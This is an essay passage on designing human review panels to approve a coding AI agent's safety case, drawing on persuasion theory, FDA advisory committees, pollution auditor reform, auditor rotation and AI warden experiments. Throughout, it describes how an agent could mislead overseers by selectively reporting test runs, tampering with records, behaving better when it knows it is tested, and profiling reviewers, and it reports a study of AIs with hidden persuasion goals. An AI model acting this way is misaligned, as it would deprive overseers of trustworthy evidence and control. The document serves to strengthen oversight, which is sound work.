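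Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota is the best rule for a decider who does not know the sender's preferences or which tests it could run. By "best" they mean that it has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what the decider achieves and what it could have achieved with that knowledge. A panel that judges each case on its merits can have very high regret, because the agent may respond by revealing nothing useful. The panel could instead threaten to reject everything unless the agent runs the best possible test. This works if the panel knows which test that is, but if the agent cannot run the test the panel demands, the panel rejects every safe request too.

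The proof assumes that the panel sticks to its quota and that the agent is partly aligned with the panel, meaning that it shares the panel's goals but also has preferences about how often each decision occurs. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this describes a generative AI agent whose training rewarded the style of its output regardless of the facts. It would not describe an agent that especially preferred unsafe systems to be approved, perhaps because they shared its hidden goals. If the agent could have any preferences, a quota is still the best rule, but the panel has to set it for the least informative evidence the agent might provide. If that evidence could be worthless, and only 30% of requests are safe, a panel with a threshold of 0.5 should set its quota at zero.

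An exact quota also forces the panel to approve 30 requests even when only 10 look safe. A cap of 30 would avoid this, and in the example it gives the agent the same incentive, because the agent can reach the cap with an accurate test. But the proof concerns exact shares, so it does not establish that caps work as well in general. Neither a quota nor a cap is much use for a rare decision, such as whether to release a new flagship model.

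### When the agent cheats or the members make mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot hide or alter a result, but an agent that runs its own tests may be able to do both. Suppose the panel requires unanimity, so the agent uses a test that only one unsafe system in 21 passes. If the result varies at random from run to run, and the agent can run the test ten times and report only a single pass, 39% of unsafe systems will pass at least once. The panel would approve all of those systems unless it knew about the extra runs, in which case it would discount the result.

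Two recent models drop the assumption that the sender commits to a test in advance. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who gathers several results and reveals one. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), the sender knows the truth and cannot lie but can choose what to disclose. Such a sender can sometimes do as well as one that committed to a test, provided that the outcome is at least as good for the sender in every possible case as full disclosure would be. So a panel cannot count on an agent being less persuasive just because it hasn't committed to a test. Software that automatically records every run, outside the agent's control, would at least prevent it from hiding unfavorable results.

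*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender that can sometimes tamper with an official report by replacing it with its own message. Suppose the panel knows that the agent can do this 10% of the time. Even if the test is perfect, a reported pass then means that the system is safe with a probability of only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. A member who approves only at a probability of 0.9 or higher would have to reject every system, including the safe ones. That member could approve a system only if the chance of tampering were no more than one in 21. A very strict threshold is therefore practical only if the test records are secure.

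The models also assume that members interpret every result correctly, but unsure participants in the trust experiments often followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times. This assumption is a serious weakness in Akkar's proposal, because an agent facing a sole decider needs to mislead only one person.

Suppose that whenever an unsafe system fails its test, the agent has a 10% chance of persuading each member to approve it, independently of the others. If the strictest member decides alone, false approvals rise from 5% to 14%. If three members must agree unanimously, false approvals stay at about 5%, because the agent would have to persuade all three. Unanimity loses this advantage if the same argument persuades every member.

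Unanimity also blocks more safe systems when members make mistakes. If each member wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, again independently, a three-member panel that requires unanimity blocks 27% of them, compared with 10% for a sole decider. A compromise is to require approval from the strictest member and one other person. On the same assumptions, this pair would approve about 6% of unsafe systems and block 19% of safe ones.

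## Drug advisory committees that hear from the company seeking approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States designs and pays for the trials, then uses the results to argue for approval, much as the coding agent builds and runs its own tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug. In difficult cases, it may first consult a committee of outside experts, who hear from both the company and the FDA's own scientists before voting.

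### From nomination to decision

The FDA has several dozen of these committees, each for a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. Most members are doctors, statisticians or other researchers who work elsewhere and serve for up to four years. Career staff used to select them. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that three officials said new members now need White House approval.

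Before a meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers normally each write a briefing document. The reviewers receive the data on individual patients and can redo the statistics, so they may discover that a benefit disappears once they count the patients who dropped out. The public typically sees the documents only two business days before the meeting. In *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked for five to seven.

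At the meeting, the company presents first and FDA reviewers second, and committee members question both. Patients, doctors and other members of the public can then speak at an open hearing. The committee then discusses the FDA's questions and votes on some of them. The vote is advisory, and FDA officials make the decision later.

A company can influence the public hearing indirectly. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing on Sprout Pharmaceuticals' drug for low sexual desire in women. Many of the speakers who urged approval had received money from Sprout, such as for travel, or represented groups in an allied coalition. A review panel might similarly hear from engineers who are tired of signing off on the agent's changes. Their experience is relevant, but they should say whether the agent helped them write their statements.

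The wording of the question matters too. In July 2026, a committee voted 10 to 3 in favour of Replimune's melanoma therapy. Carey reports in *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom* that the members were judging whether the trial's results were evaluable and clinically meaningful. That is an easier test than whether the therapy deserved approval. The coding agent therefore shouldn't draft the panel's question, because "Did the agent meet its test targets?" would probably get more yes votes than "Is it safe to stop checking its changes?"

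The reviewers' separate analysis is probably the most useful part of this process for an AI review panel to copy. It lets members compare two readings of the same data, one of them by people who gain nothing from approval. This protection weakened in the review of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. In 2020, FDA staff worked closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and the two gave the committee a joint briefing document. The document still included a critical review by an FDA statistician, and no committee member voted to accept Biogen's one positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it in 2021.

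In the coding example, an engineer from another team could write the second analysis from the raw test records before reading the agent's safety case. Otherwise the engineer might check only the claims in the safety case and miss what the agent left out.

### When the agency overrules its advisers

The FDA has agreed with 97% of its advisory committees' yes votes but only 67% of their no votes, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. A no vote is therefore less likely to match the agency's final decision.

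Suppose an AI review panel votes against 90 of every 100 unsafe proposals, and the final decision-maker follows every yes vote but overrules a third of the no votes. If the overruling is unrelated to the proposals' merits, 40 unsafe proposals go through, 10 that the panel approved and 30 on which the decision-maker overruled it. FDA officials presumably choose their exceptions better than that, since they know things the committee doesn't. The figure for an AI developer would depend on why its managers overruled the panel.

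There are still good reasons to keep the vote separate from the decision. The members can judge whether the agent is safe without weighing how much engineering time the sign-off takes, and everyone can see if a manager overrules them. To keep these benefits and limit the danger, a company could let a manager reject a proposal the panel had approved, but approve one it had rejected only after getting new evidence and taking it back to the panel. The agent shouldn't have private access to the manager between the vote and the decision, or it could try again to persuade the manager alone.

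### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA can usually choose whether to consult a committee, and it has been consulting them less often. Research by Joseph Daval, reported by AJMC, a medical journal's news service, found that about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021. Lawrence reports that the agency held 38 advisory meetings across all product types in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

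In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said the agency wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs. He considered them a lot of work, and redundant now that the FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Former officials replied that a letter explains a decision already made, whereas a meeting lets outsiders raise questions beforehand. Tidmarsh left the agency that autumn.

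The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted disagreements in three of seven cases that year, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In two of the three, the agency approved a drug that the committee had voted against. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

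The FDA resumed committee meetings on individual products in 2026. It had cancelled a 2025 meeting on Capricor's treatment for Duchenne, a muscle disease, and rejected the product. Fidler (2026) reports in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* that a committee considered it in July 2026 and concluded that Capricor had not proved the treatment's benefits. Replimune won its vote the next day despite persistent concerns among FDA scientists, according to *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026). In September the agency began a nationwide search for new committee members (FDA, 2026).

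An AI developer that can choose when to consult its panel might avoid it whenever the answer could be unwelcome. It would be safer to list in advance the decisions that must go to the panel, such as every request to remove a human check.

Another July meeting shows how much depends on who appoints the members. The committee was deciding whether to recommend letting specialist pharmacies prepare seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that many people inject for supposed health benefits. Its earlier members were mostly academics and had rejected a series of peptides. The new committee included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specializing in peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026).

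FDA scientists unanimously opposed all seven peptides, but the committee backed six (ABC News, *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides*, 2026). The vote on BPC-157, the best known, was eight to six with one abstention, so a single switched vote would have produced a tie. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) notes that the yes votes came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, which stood to gain. These members argued that patients would otherwise buy the drugs on an unregulated market. The argument is serious, but the vote doesn't show how many impartial experts it would have convinced. The separate staff analysis was available but did not change the outcome.

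### Voting in turn and voting at once

Before 2007, committee members usually voted aloud, one after another, so those near the end had heard nearly all the other votes. This order allows herding, in which people vote against their own assessment because earlier votes point the other way. Herding differs from giving in to social pressure, and it can be rational for each person.

Suppose five members vote in turn on a drug that they all initially think is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and votes for the answer that seems more likely given that impression and the earlier votes. If the first two vote yes, a third member with a negative impression has two signs in favour and one against, and so votes yes. The fourth and fifth members learn nothing from the third vote, because it would have been yes either way. They are therefore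 in the same position as the third member and also vote yes. As a result, two early mistakes can lead all five members to vote for the wrong answer.

| Result for five members | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 82% | 84% |
| Vote is unanimous | 58% | 17% |
| Chance that a unanimous vote is wrong | 16% | 1.4% |

As with the shared misleading file, the majority vote loses little accuracy, but a unanimous vote becomes much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

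In November 2007, the FDA published its *Draft Guidance for Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Members* (FDA, 2007) on voting, and committees moved to simultaneous votes, often cast by pressing a button. After everyone has voted, the agency announces how each member voted, and members explain their votes for the record. The FDA's guidance rejects secret ballots because the public should be able to know which expert holds each opinion. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, connect this preference for openness with the widespread suspicion that experts collude with the drug industry. The title of their later chapter, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), describes the compromise well, since each vote is secret until everyone has voted and public afterwards.

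The share of questions with unanimous votes fell from around 45% to 26%. One would expect this drop if members had been herding, but it doesn't prove that they were. The agency may have brought different kinds of drugs to the committees after 2007, and it was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, which could have changed who served.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) tried to separate herding from ordinary agreement. An earlier version of their study (Newham and Midjord, 2018) used more than ten thousand votes cast under the two systems. In their model, some members rely only on their own reading of the evidence, while others also consider the votes so far. All members want to give the right answer, but they can differ in how cautious they are. They used the model to estimate what share of members must be considering earlier votes to explain the actual votes.

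The 2007 change to simultaneous voting makes it possible to estimate herding. When members vote in turn and the fifth joins four earlier yes votes, the fifth may have herded, or the drug may be good. Members who vote at the same time can't copy earlier votes, so the later meetings indicate roughly how often members agree without herding. Newham and Midjord could therefore attribute some of the additional agreement in the earlier meetings to herding.

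They estimate that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, or about one vote on a committee of eleven. The second figure is much lower because a willing member herds only when the earlier votes conflict with their own view and are lopsided enough to outweigh it. Both figures depend on the model, since nobody recorded what members privately thought before they voted.

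Simultaneous voting also leaves the preceding discussion unchanged. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* analyses meetings of a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005, where the seating plan determined the order of speaking. Under both voting methods, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. Simple herding would predict the opposite, because later members have heard more of their colleagues' opinions. However, the analysis covers only meetings with a split vote, so it excludes any in which everyone followed the first speakers. The cause of the pattern is unclear, but a chair could easily draw the speaking order by lot.

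A human panel reviewing an AI system could improve slightly on the FDA's procedure. FDA committee members explain their votes after seeing the result, so a member who voted alone may soften their reasons. Panel members could instead submit a vote and a short written reason together, and the chair could reveal them all at once. If several members gave the same reason, the final decision-maker would see that their votes rest on one argument.

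### Members with ties to the company

Many of the people who know most about a drug have worked for the company that makes it, as consultants or researchers. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined the declared financial interests of 1,379 drug committee members and almost 16,000 of their votes over 15 years.

Pham-Kanter found that committee members with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval had odds of voting for approval about 1.5 times as high as members without ties. For someone otherwise equally likely to vote either way, that raises the chance of a yes vote from 50% to 60%. Members who served on an advisory board for that company alone had odds about five times as high, which would raise the chance to 83%. But Pham-Kanter found no such bias in members who also had ties to the company's competitors.

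One possible reason is that the interests of someone with several clients partly cancel out, since a new drug may take sales from another client's product. Another is that many companies seek out the leading experts, who can risk offending any one of them. Companies may also hire people who already admire their products. In that case the tie would reflect the member's opinion rather than cause it, but a panel full of such people would favor the company just as much.

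Other research has found weaker effects. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, an earlier article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the majority verdict at any meeting it analysed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as level of expertise explained members' votes better than their finances did.

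These findings support the argument that a ban on everyone with ties would exclude too much expertise. A report by the Searle Civil Justice Institute cites commentators inside and outside the FDA who fear that strict rules weaken the agency's decisions. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, point out that industry ties may go together with relevant knowledge. For a rare disease, the only doctors who have treated enough patients may have done so in a company's trial. A committee without them would have to rely more on the company's explanations, and so might be easier to persuade.

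Public Citizen takes the stricter view that the FDA should almost never let members with conflicts vote. The two positions are compatible if experts with close ties can advise the committee without voting, for example by answering questions in the open session and leaving before the discussion. This would keep most of their knowledge available and remove the votes most likely to be biased, though these experts could still persuade the voting members.

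For an AI panel, Pham-Kanter's results suggest asking whether a reviewer depends on one developer, not just whether they have ever worked in the industry. Someone who has tested systems for four competing companies may be a better choice than someone with a single consulting contract. Employees on a developer's internal panel all depend on that one developer, usually for much more money than a consulting fee, so at least some voting members should come from outside.

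Strong convictions, like money, can bias a committee member. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* also discusses members who hold such convictions about a question before the meeting. A reviewer who has publicly predicted that coding agents will soon need no supervision might find it hard to vote against one, even without owning shares in its developer.

### Trial results that the sponsor cannot see

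Large clinical trials often have a different kind of panel, called a data monitoring committee. A few doctors and statisticians check the results while the trial is running, in case the treatment is doing harm or is already so clearly effective that withholding it would be wrong. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, must not learn how the treatment is doing, because it could then change the trial's main measure to one on which the drug looked better, or stop the trial when the results looked good by chance.

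The committee's meetings have an open part and a closed part. The sponsor can attend the open part, which deals with matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed part, members see the results for each treatment group. An independent statistician, who has no other role in running the trial, prepares these results so that the sponsor's statisticians don't have to see them. Afterwards, the committee tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

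The members also agree in advance how strong the results must be to justify stopping the trial. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers use the usual test, which wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If they test five times as the data accumulate and stop at the first positive result, they will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at an early check than at the end.

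In December 2006, the monitoring committee for Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer, which had been promoting torcetrapib to investors only days earlier, abandoned the drug.

A monitoring committee can also notice selective reporting. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The committee had seen more recent data and objected that the company might have used outdated figures. Within days, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76%. The difference was small, but only people who had seen the complete results could have noticed it.

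A review panel could use this arrangement when it allows a cautious trial instead of a final yes or no. For example, the company might drop the human sign-off for a randomly chosen half of the agent's minor changes for three months. An independent analyst would compare the two halves in private and report to the panel, while the agent and the team that built it would learn only whether the trial was continuing. Otherwise, an agent that knew it was close to the stopping limit could behave carefully until the next check passed. Such a trial suits only changes that engineers can undo, because a monitoring committee can't stop a harm until some of it has happened.

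Closed sessions don't make the committee fully independent, because the sponsor commonly selects and pays the members. Members who hope for more such work have a reason not to challenge the sponsor.

### Where an AI agent differs from a drug

Unlike a drug, an AI agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would on a real server. Even an honest second analysis of the test records would then be too favourable. The second analyst should therefore be able to add a few tests that the agent can't easily distinguish from ordinary work.

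An approved drug also remains the same substance, whereas a developer may update its agent every few weeks. A panel's approval should apply only to the version it examined, with the permissions that version had. But if every small update needed a full review, the panel would soon approve them out of habit, so the developer and the panel would have to agree beforehand which changes were large enough to require a new vote.

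Publishing everything is also riskier when the panel faces an AI system. Drug companies already prepare hard for committee meetings. The maker of an eye drug told Lawrence's newspaper that it had spent millions on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations for a meeting that the FDA then called off. An AI agent with transcripts of past meetings could rehearse thousands of times, at little cost, against imitations of each panel member. The FDA's practice of publishing named votes and detailed reasons would give it the material it needed. The panel could instead give its full reasons to the final decision-maker and publish a version that does not identify which arguments persuaded which members.

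The FDA also has a large permanent staff of reviewers and usually takes months to assess an application. An AI developer might give its panel a week. One engineer can't repeat all 400 tests in that time, but could rerun a random sample of 20 and another 20 that seem most important. If 10% of the agent's reported results were false, the random sample would include at least one about 88% of the time. It would be much less likely to include a single false result, so the engineer would have to look for one deliberately.

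## Environmental auditors in Gujarat and the rotation of auditors

Rerunning the agent's tests protects the panel only if the engineer who does it reports the results honestly. If the team that wants approval chooses and pays the engineer, it could respond to an honest report by hiring someone else next time. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, and a field experiment measured what happened when they no longer did.

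### Auditors chosen by the factory

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

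Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 factories that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of the factories to new rules for two years and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

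Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

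Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, the results that auditors invented mostly fell just within the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. A panel could look for the same pattern. If the pass mark is 95% and many of the agent's test scores are 95% or 96%, an engineer should rerun those tests first.

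About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). That is a 28% reduction according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

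The cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with under 10% for factories less than 50% over. Factories responded to honest reports when the regulator was likely to act on them. If a developer can ignore a bad test result without consequence, more accurate testing may not make its agents safer.

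### Which part of the reform did the work

Every factory under the new rules was subject to all of the changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The results do indicate that the reform changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules.

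The bonus for accuracy probably helped. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old rules. But the bonus started at the same time for everyone under the new rules, so another change at that time may have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped. Audit firms became more accurate at factories under the old rules if they had recently had an unexpected repeat visit at one.

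The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without checks, a higher fee pays auditors more for the same invented numbers. Checks protect only weakly if factories still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency still win business. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has a reason to skip them, no matter who assigned the audit.

An AI developer could copy the whole package by paying into a fund run by an outside body. That body would draw testers by lot from a qualified pool, pay them a flat fee and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The fee should cover the time the work takes, because a tester who is paid for one day will probably not spend a week looking for what the agent left out.

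Random repeats, like the engineer's random sample of 20 tests, would probably miss a single false result, so the second team should repeat every test the decision depends on and sample only the rest. Even then, repeating tests can't settle some claims, such as whether an agent would misuse its permissions a year from now. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that could help, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A company could plant a known flaw in some practice files and see which reviewers find it. This would give reviewers the clear feedback they rarely get from real decisions, and give the company a basis for rewarding accuracy.

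Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence who audits which factory, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes, also reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee. J-PAL says the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but gives no details of repeat visits or accuracy bonuses in the statewide scheme, and no figures on false reports since 2015. If the regulator dropped the checks, the original results may not hold statewide.

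India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and the auditors' tasks include audits that a project's own proponent assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on whether the auditors are independent. The rules do forbid auditors to review their own work. By that standard, the coding agent could not summarize its own test results for the panel.

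### Replacing auditors after a fixed term

Gujarat's old system already had a form of rotation, the three-year limit, but false reports were still common. Each factory could hire another auditor who wanted its business. Rotation limits how long a reviewer and an interested party deal with each other, but it does little good if the interested party picks the replacement.

Most of the evidence on rotation comes from financial auditing. Some countries make a company change the partner who leads its audit, while others make it change the whole audit firm. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, sets out the arguments on both sides. Over the years, an auditor may come to trust the company's managers too much and repeat routine checks. A successor brings a fresh view but may miss serious errors while learning the business. Auditors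 who know they will soon leave also have less reason to study the company closely.

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, examines the corrections that auditors in China required to companies' draft accounts. The accountants' professional body ACCA (2018) reports that auditors required corrections in 77% of audits in a partner's final year and 75% in a new partner's first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Corrections that lowered profits were nearly twice as common as those that raised them.

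The final-year figure is surprising if familiarity is the main problem, because by then the partner has had the most time to grow close to the client. Partners are probably more careful when they know a successor will soon read their files. A panel could get some of this benefit without replacing anyone by having an outside reviewer reread a random sample of its past decisions. But the figures don't prove that the audits were better, since companies might make more mistakes around a changeover. According to an article from CUHK Business School, close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors may weaken the effect of rotation in China.

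Rotation may work better when the replacement comes from outside. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found signs in Europe that a new audit firm takes a fresh look at the accounts, while a new partner within the same firm may have limited influence. An AI developer may therefore gain less from rotating its own employees through a panel than from changing the outside organization that tests its agents.

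Overall, research on auditor rotation is inconclusive. Florio reviewed 128 studies and found that favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and that favourable ones have been slightly more common since then. Results also vary with the country, the kind of rotation and the research method. Governments also differ in what they require. The European Union requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years at most. The United States requires only a new audit partner every five years. South Korea introduced firm rotation in 2006 and abandoned it after 2010.

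Firm rotation also needs enough firms. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and that the market remains concentrated. The shortage could be worse in AI testing. If only two organizations can properly test a coding agent, a developer required to switch every two years would only alternate between them.

### Rotation in bribery experiments

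Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory game in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer a bribe to a student playing an official. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 points, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk of discovery, which wiped out both players' earnings.

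A purely selfish official would take the bribe and still decide honestly, so a firm that expected this would never pay. But when the same firm and official played together throughout, they could build trust, and officials chose the manipulated decision 43.3% of the time. Pairing firms and officials at random in every round cut this to 14.3% and the average bribe by 44%.

In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption among officials, but its effect on bribers was mixed. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation made officials accept fewer bribes but did not change how many firms offered them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries behaved less corruptly under rotation. German firms also bribed less, but the effect on Chinese firms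 was not significant.

Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of research on customs officers, cites a Moldovan office that replaced 80% of its staff in 2002 and reportedly collected more in a week than in the previous month. But corruption in a Shenzhen customs division survived several rounds of rotation because the division copied bribery practices from other divisions.

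Rotation is probably less effective against persuasion by an AI system than against bribery. A briber has to trust the official to return the favour, and rotation makes that trust harder to build. But an argument can work on a stranger, as it often did in the first conversations of the trust experiments, so rotation can only remove whatever extra influence an agent gains from repeated contact.

### Rotating the people who review an AI agent

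An agent that has dealt with the same reviewer 50 times could learn from its records that this reviewer never opens the raw logs, or drops an objection after seeing enough statistics. The reviewer may also check less over time, even if the agent learns nothing. A new reviewer has neither problem at first, but doesn't know which of the agent's earlier assurances turned out to be wrong. If the new reviewer asks the agent for the case history, rotation has made the agent more influential.

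Here is an invented example of how these effects trade off. Suppose inexperience makes a reviewer miss 20% of serious flaws in their first case, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on (20% divided by the case number). Familiarity adds nothing to the miss rate in the first case, 2 percentage points in the second, 4 in the third and so on. A good handover from the previous reviewer halves the share of flaws missed through inexperience.

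| Cases before replacement | Flaws missed on average, no handover | Flaws missed on average, good handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 13% | 9% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% |
| 20 | 23% | 21% |

Without a handover, reviewers do best on their third case, but the company should keep them for five because every replacement starts with a poor first case. With a good handover, the best term is only three cases. The real numbers are unknown, but the example suggests that a company that wants short terms should first improve its handovers. The outgoing reviewer should write the handover notes without the agent's help. Replacing one panel member at a time would also ensure that some members always know the history.

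Unlike a customs office, the company can delete the AI agent's record of past reviews and keep its experienced reviewers. This would cost much less than training new people and would prevent the agent from using what it learned about a reviewer in their next case. It wouldn't cure a reviewer's own complacency, though, and the agent might still find traces of earlier reviews in files it can read.

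Fixed terms limit how much contact builds up, but a reviewer with a two-year term is still a known target for two years. Drawing reviewers by lot for each case, as in the pool of 30 suggested earlier, avoids this and stops the developer from choosing a lenient reviewer. The draw should come after the agent submits its safety case, so that the agent can't tailor it to the people who will read it. Even with a draw, the same reviewers will sometimes be selected again.

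Hiding reviewers' identities from the agent addresses that problem, because the agent can't easily use what it knows about people it doesn't recognize. But their identities may be hard to keep secret. U4 describes how a secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold the confidential rotation schedule to criminal groups, who then knew where each officer was working. The coding agent might find the reviewers' rotation schedule in a calendar. It might also recognize a reviewer by their writing style or favourite questions, so the chair could put every question to it in the same plain wording. The company should still record who served on each case, so that reviewers remain accountable to people.

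Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose applying rotation to AI oversight. They draw on the practice of rotating human regulators, who may otherwise adopt the outlook of the industry they regulate. They suggest periodically changing the versions of AI agents, the partners those agents work with and the AI systems that monitor them, along with using random audits and changing pseudonyms. Their aim is to stop AI agents from colluding with each other, not to protect people from persuasion.

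Idowu and colleagues propose rotation but report no experiment on it. They acknowledge that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent very easily, a difficulty that human institutions don't face. A new version may therefore behave much like the old one, and two monitoring systems built on the same model may miss the same problems. A company could test rotation of its human reviewers by planting known flaws in an agent's routine reports for several months. It would randomly assign each report to a permanent reviewer, a rotating reviewer, or a permanent reviewer whose past dealings with the agent it could not remember, then compare how many flaws each group missed.

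## Giving the panel an opposing AI

A reviewer who has a week to read 400 test records will miss some details. The panel could ask a second AI to read them all and look for faults in the coding agent's case, much as FDA staff check a drug company's analysis. Researchers have tried several versions of this idea.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. One might argue that the coding agent can work safely without the human sign-off, and the other that it can't. In a critique, an AI reviews the safety case and lists any faults, but it needn't argue for rejection if it finds none. A warden follows the conversation between the agent and a panel member and warns the member of manipulation. A devil's advocate joins the members' own discussion and argues against whatever most of them seem to favour.

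### A warden that warns the listener

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a warden with 120 people. Each person made four decisions, each after chatting with an AI: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four chats, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or grant access to their entire home directory. In the other two, it helped honestly.

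Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read each message and could send them private notes. The warden couldn't block the first AI's messages, talk to that AI or see its private reasoning. The researchers then repeated the experiment with AI models playing the participants, across 14 scenarios and 16,212 conversations.

| Who made the decision | Persuader succeeded without a warden | Persuader succeeded with a warden | Fall in right decisions when the AI was honest |
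|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| AI models playing people | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

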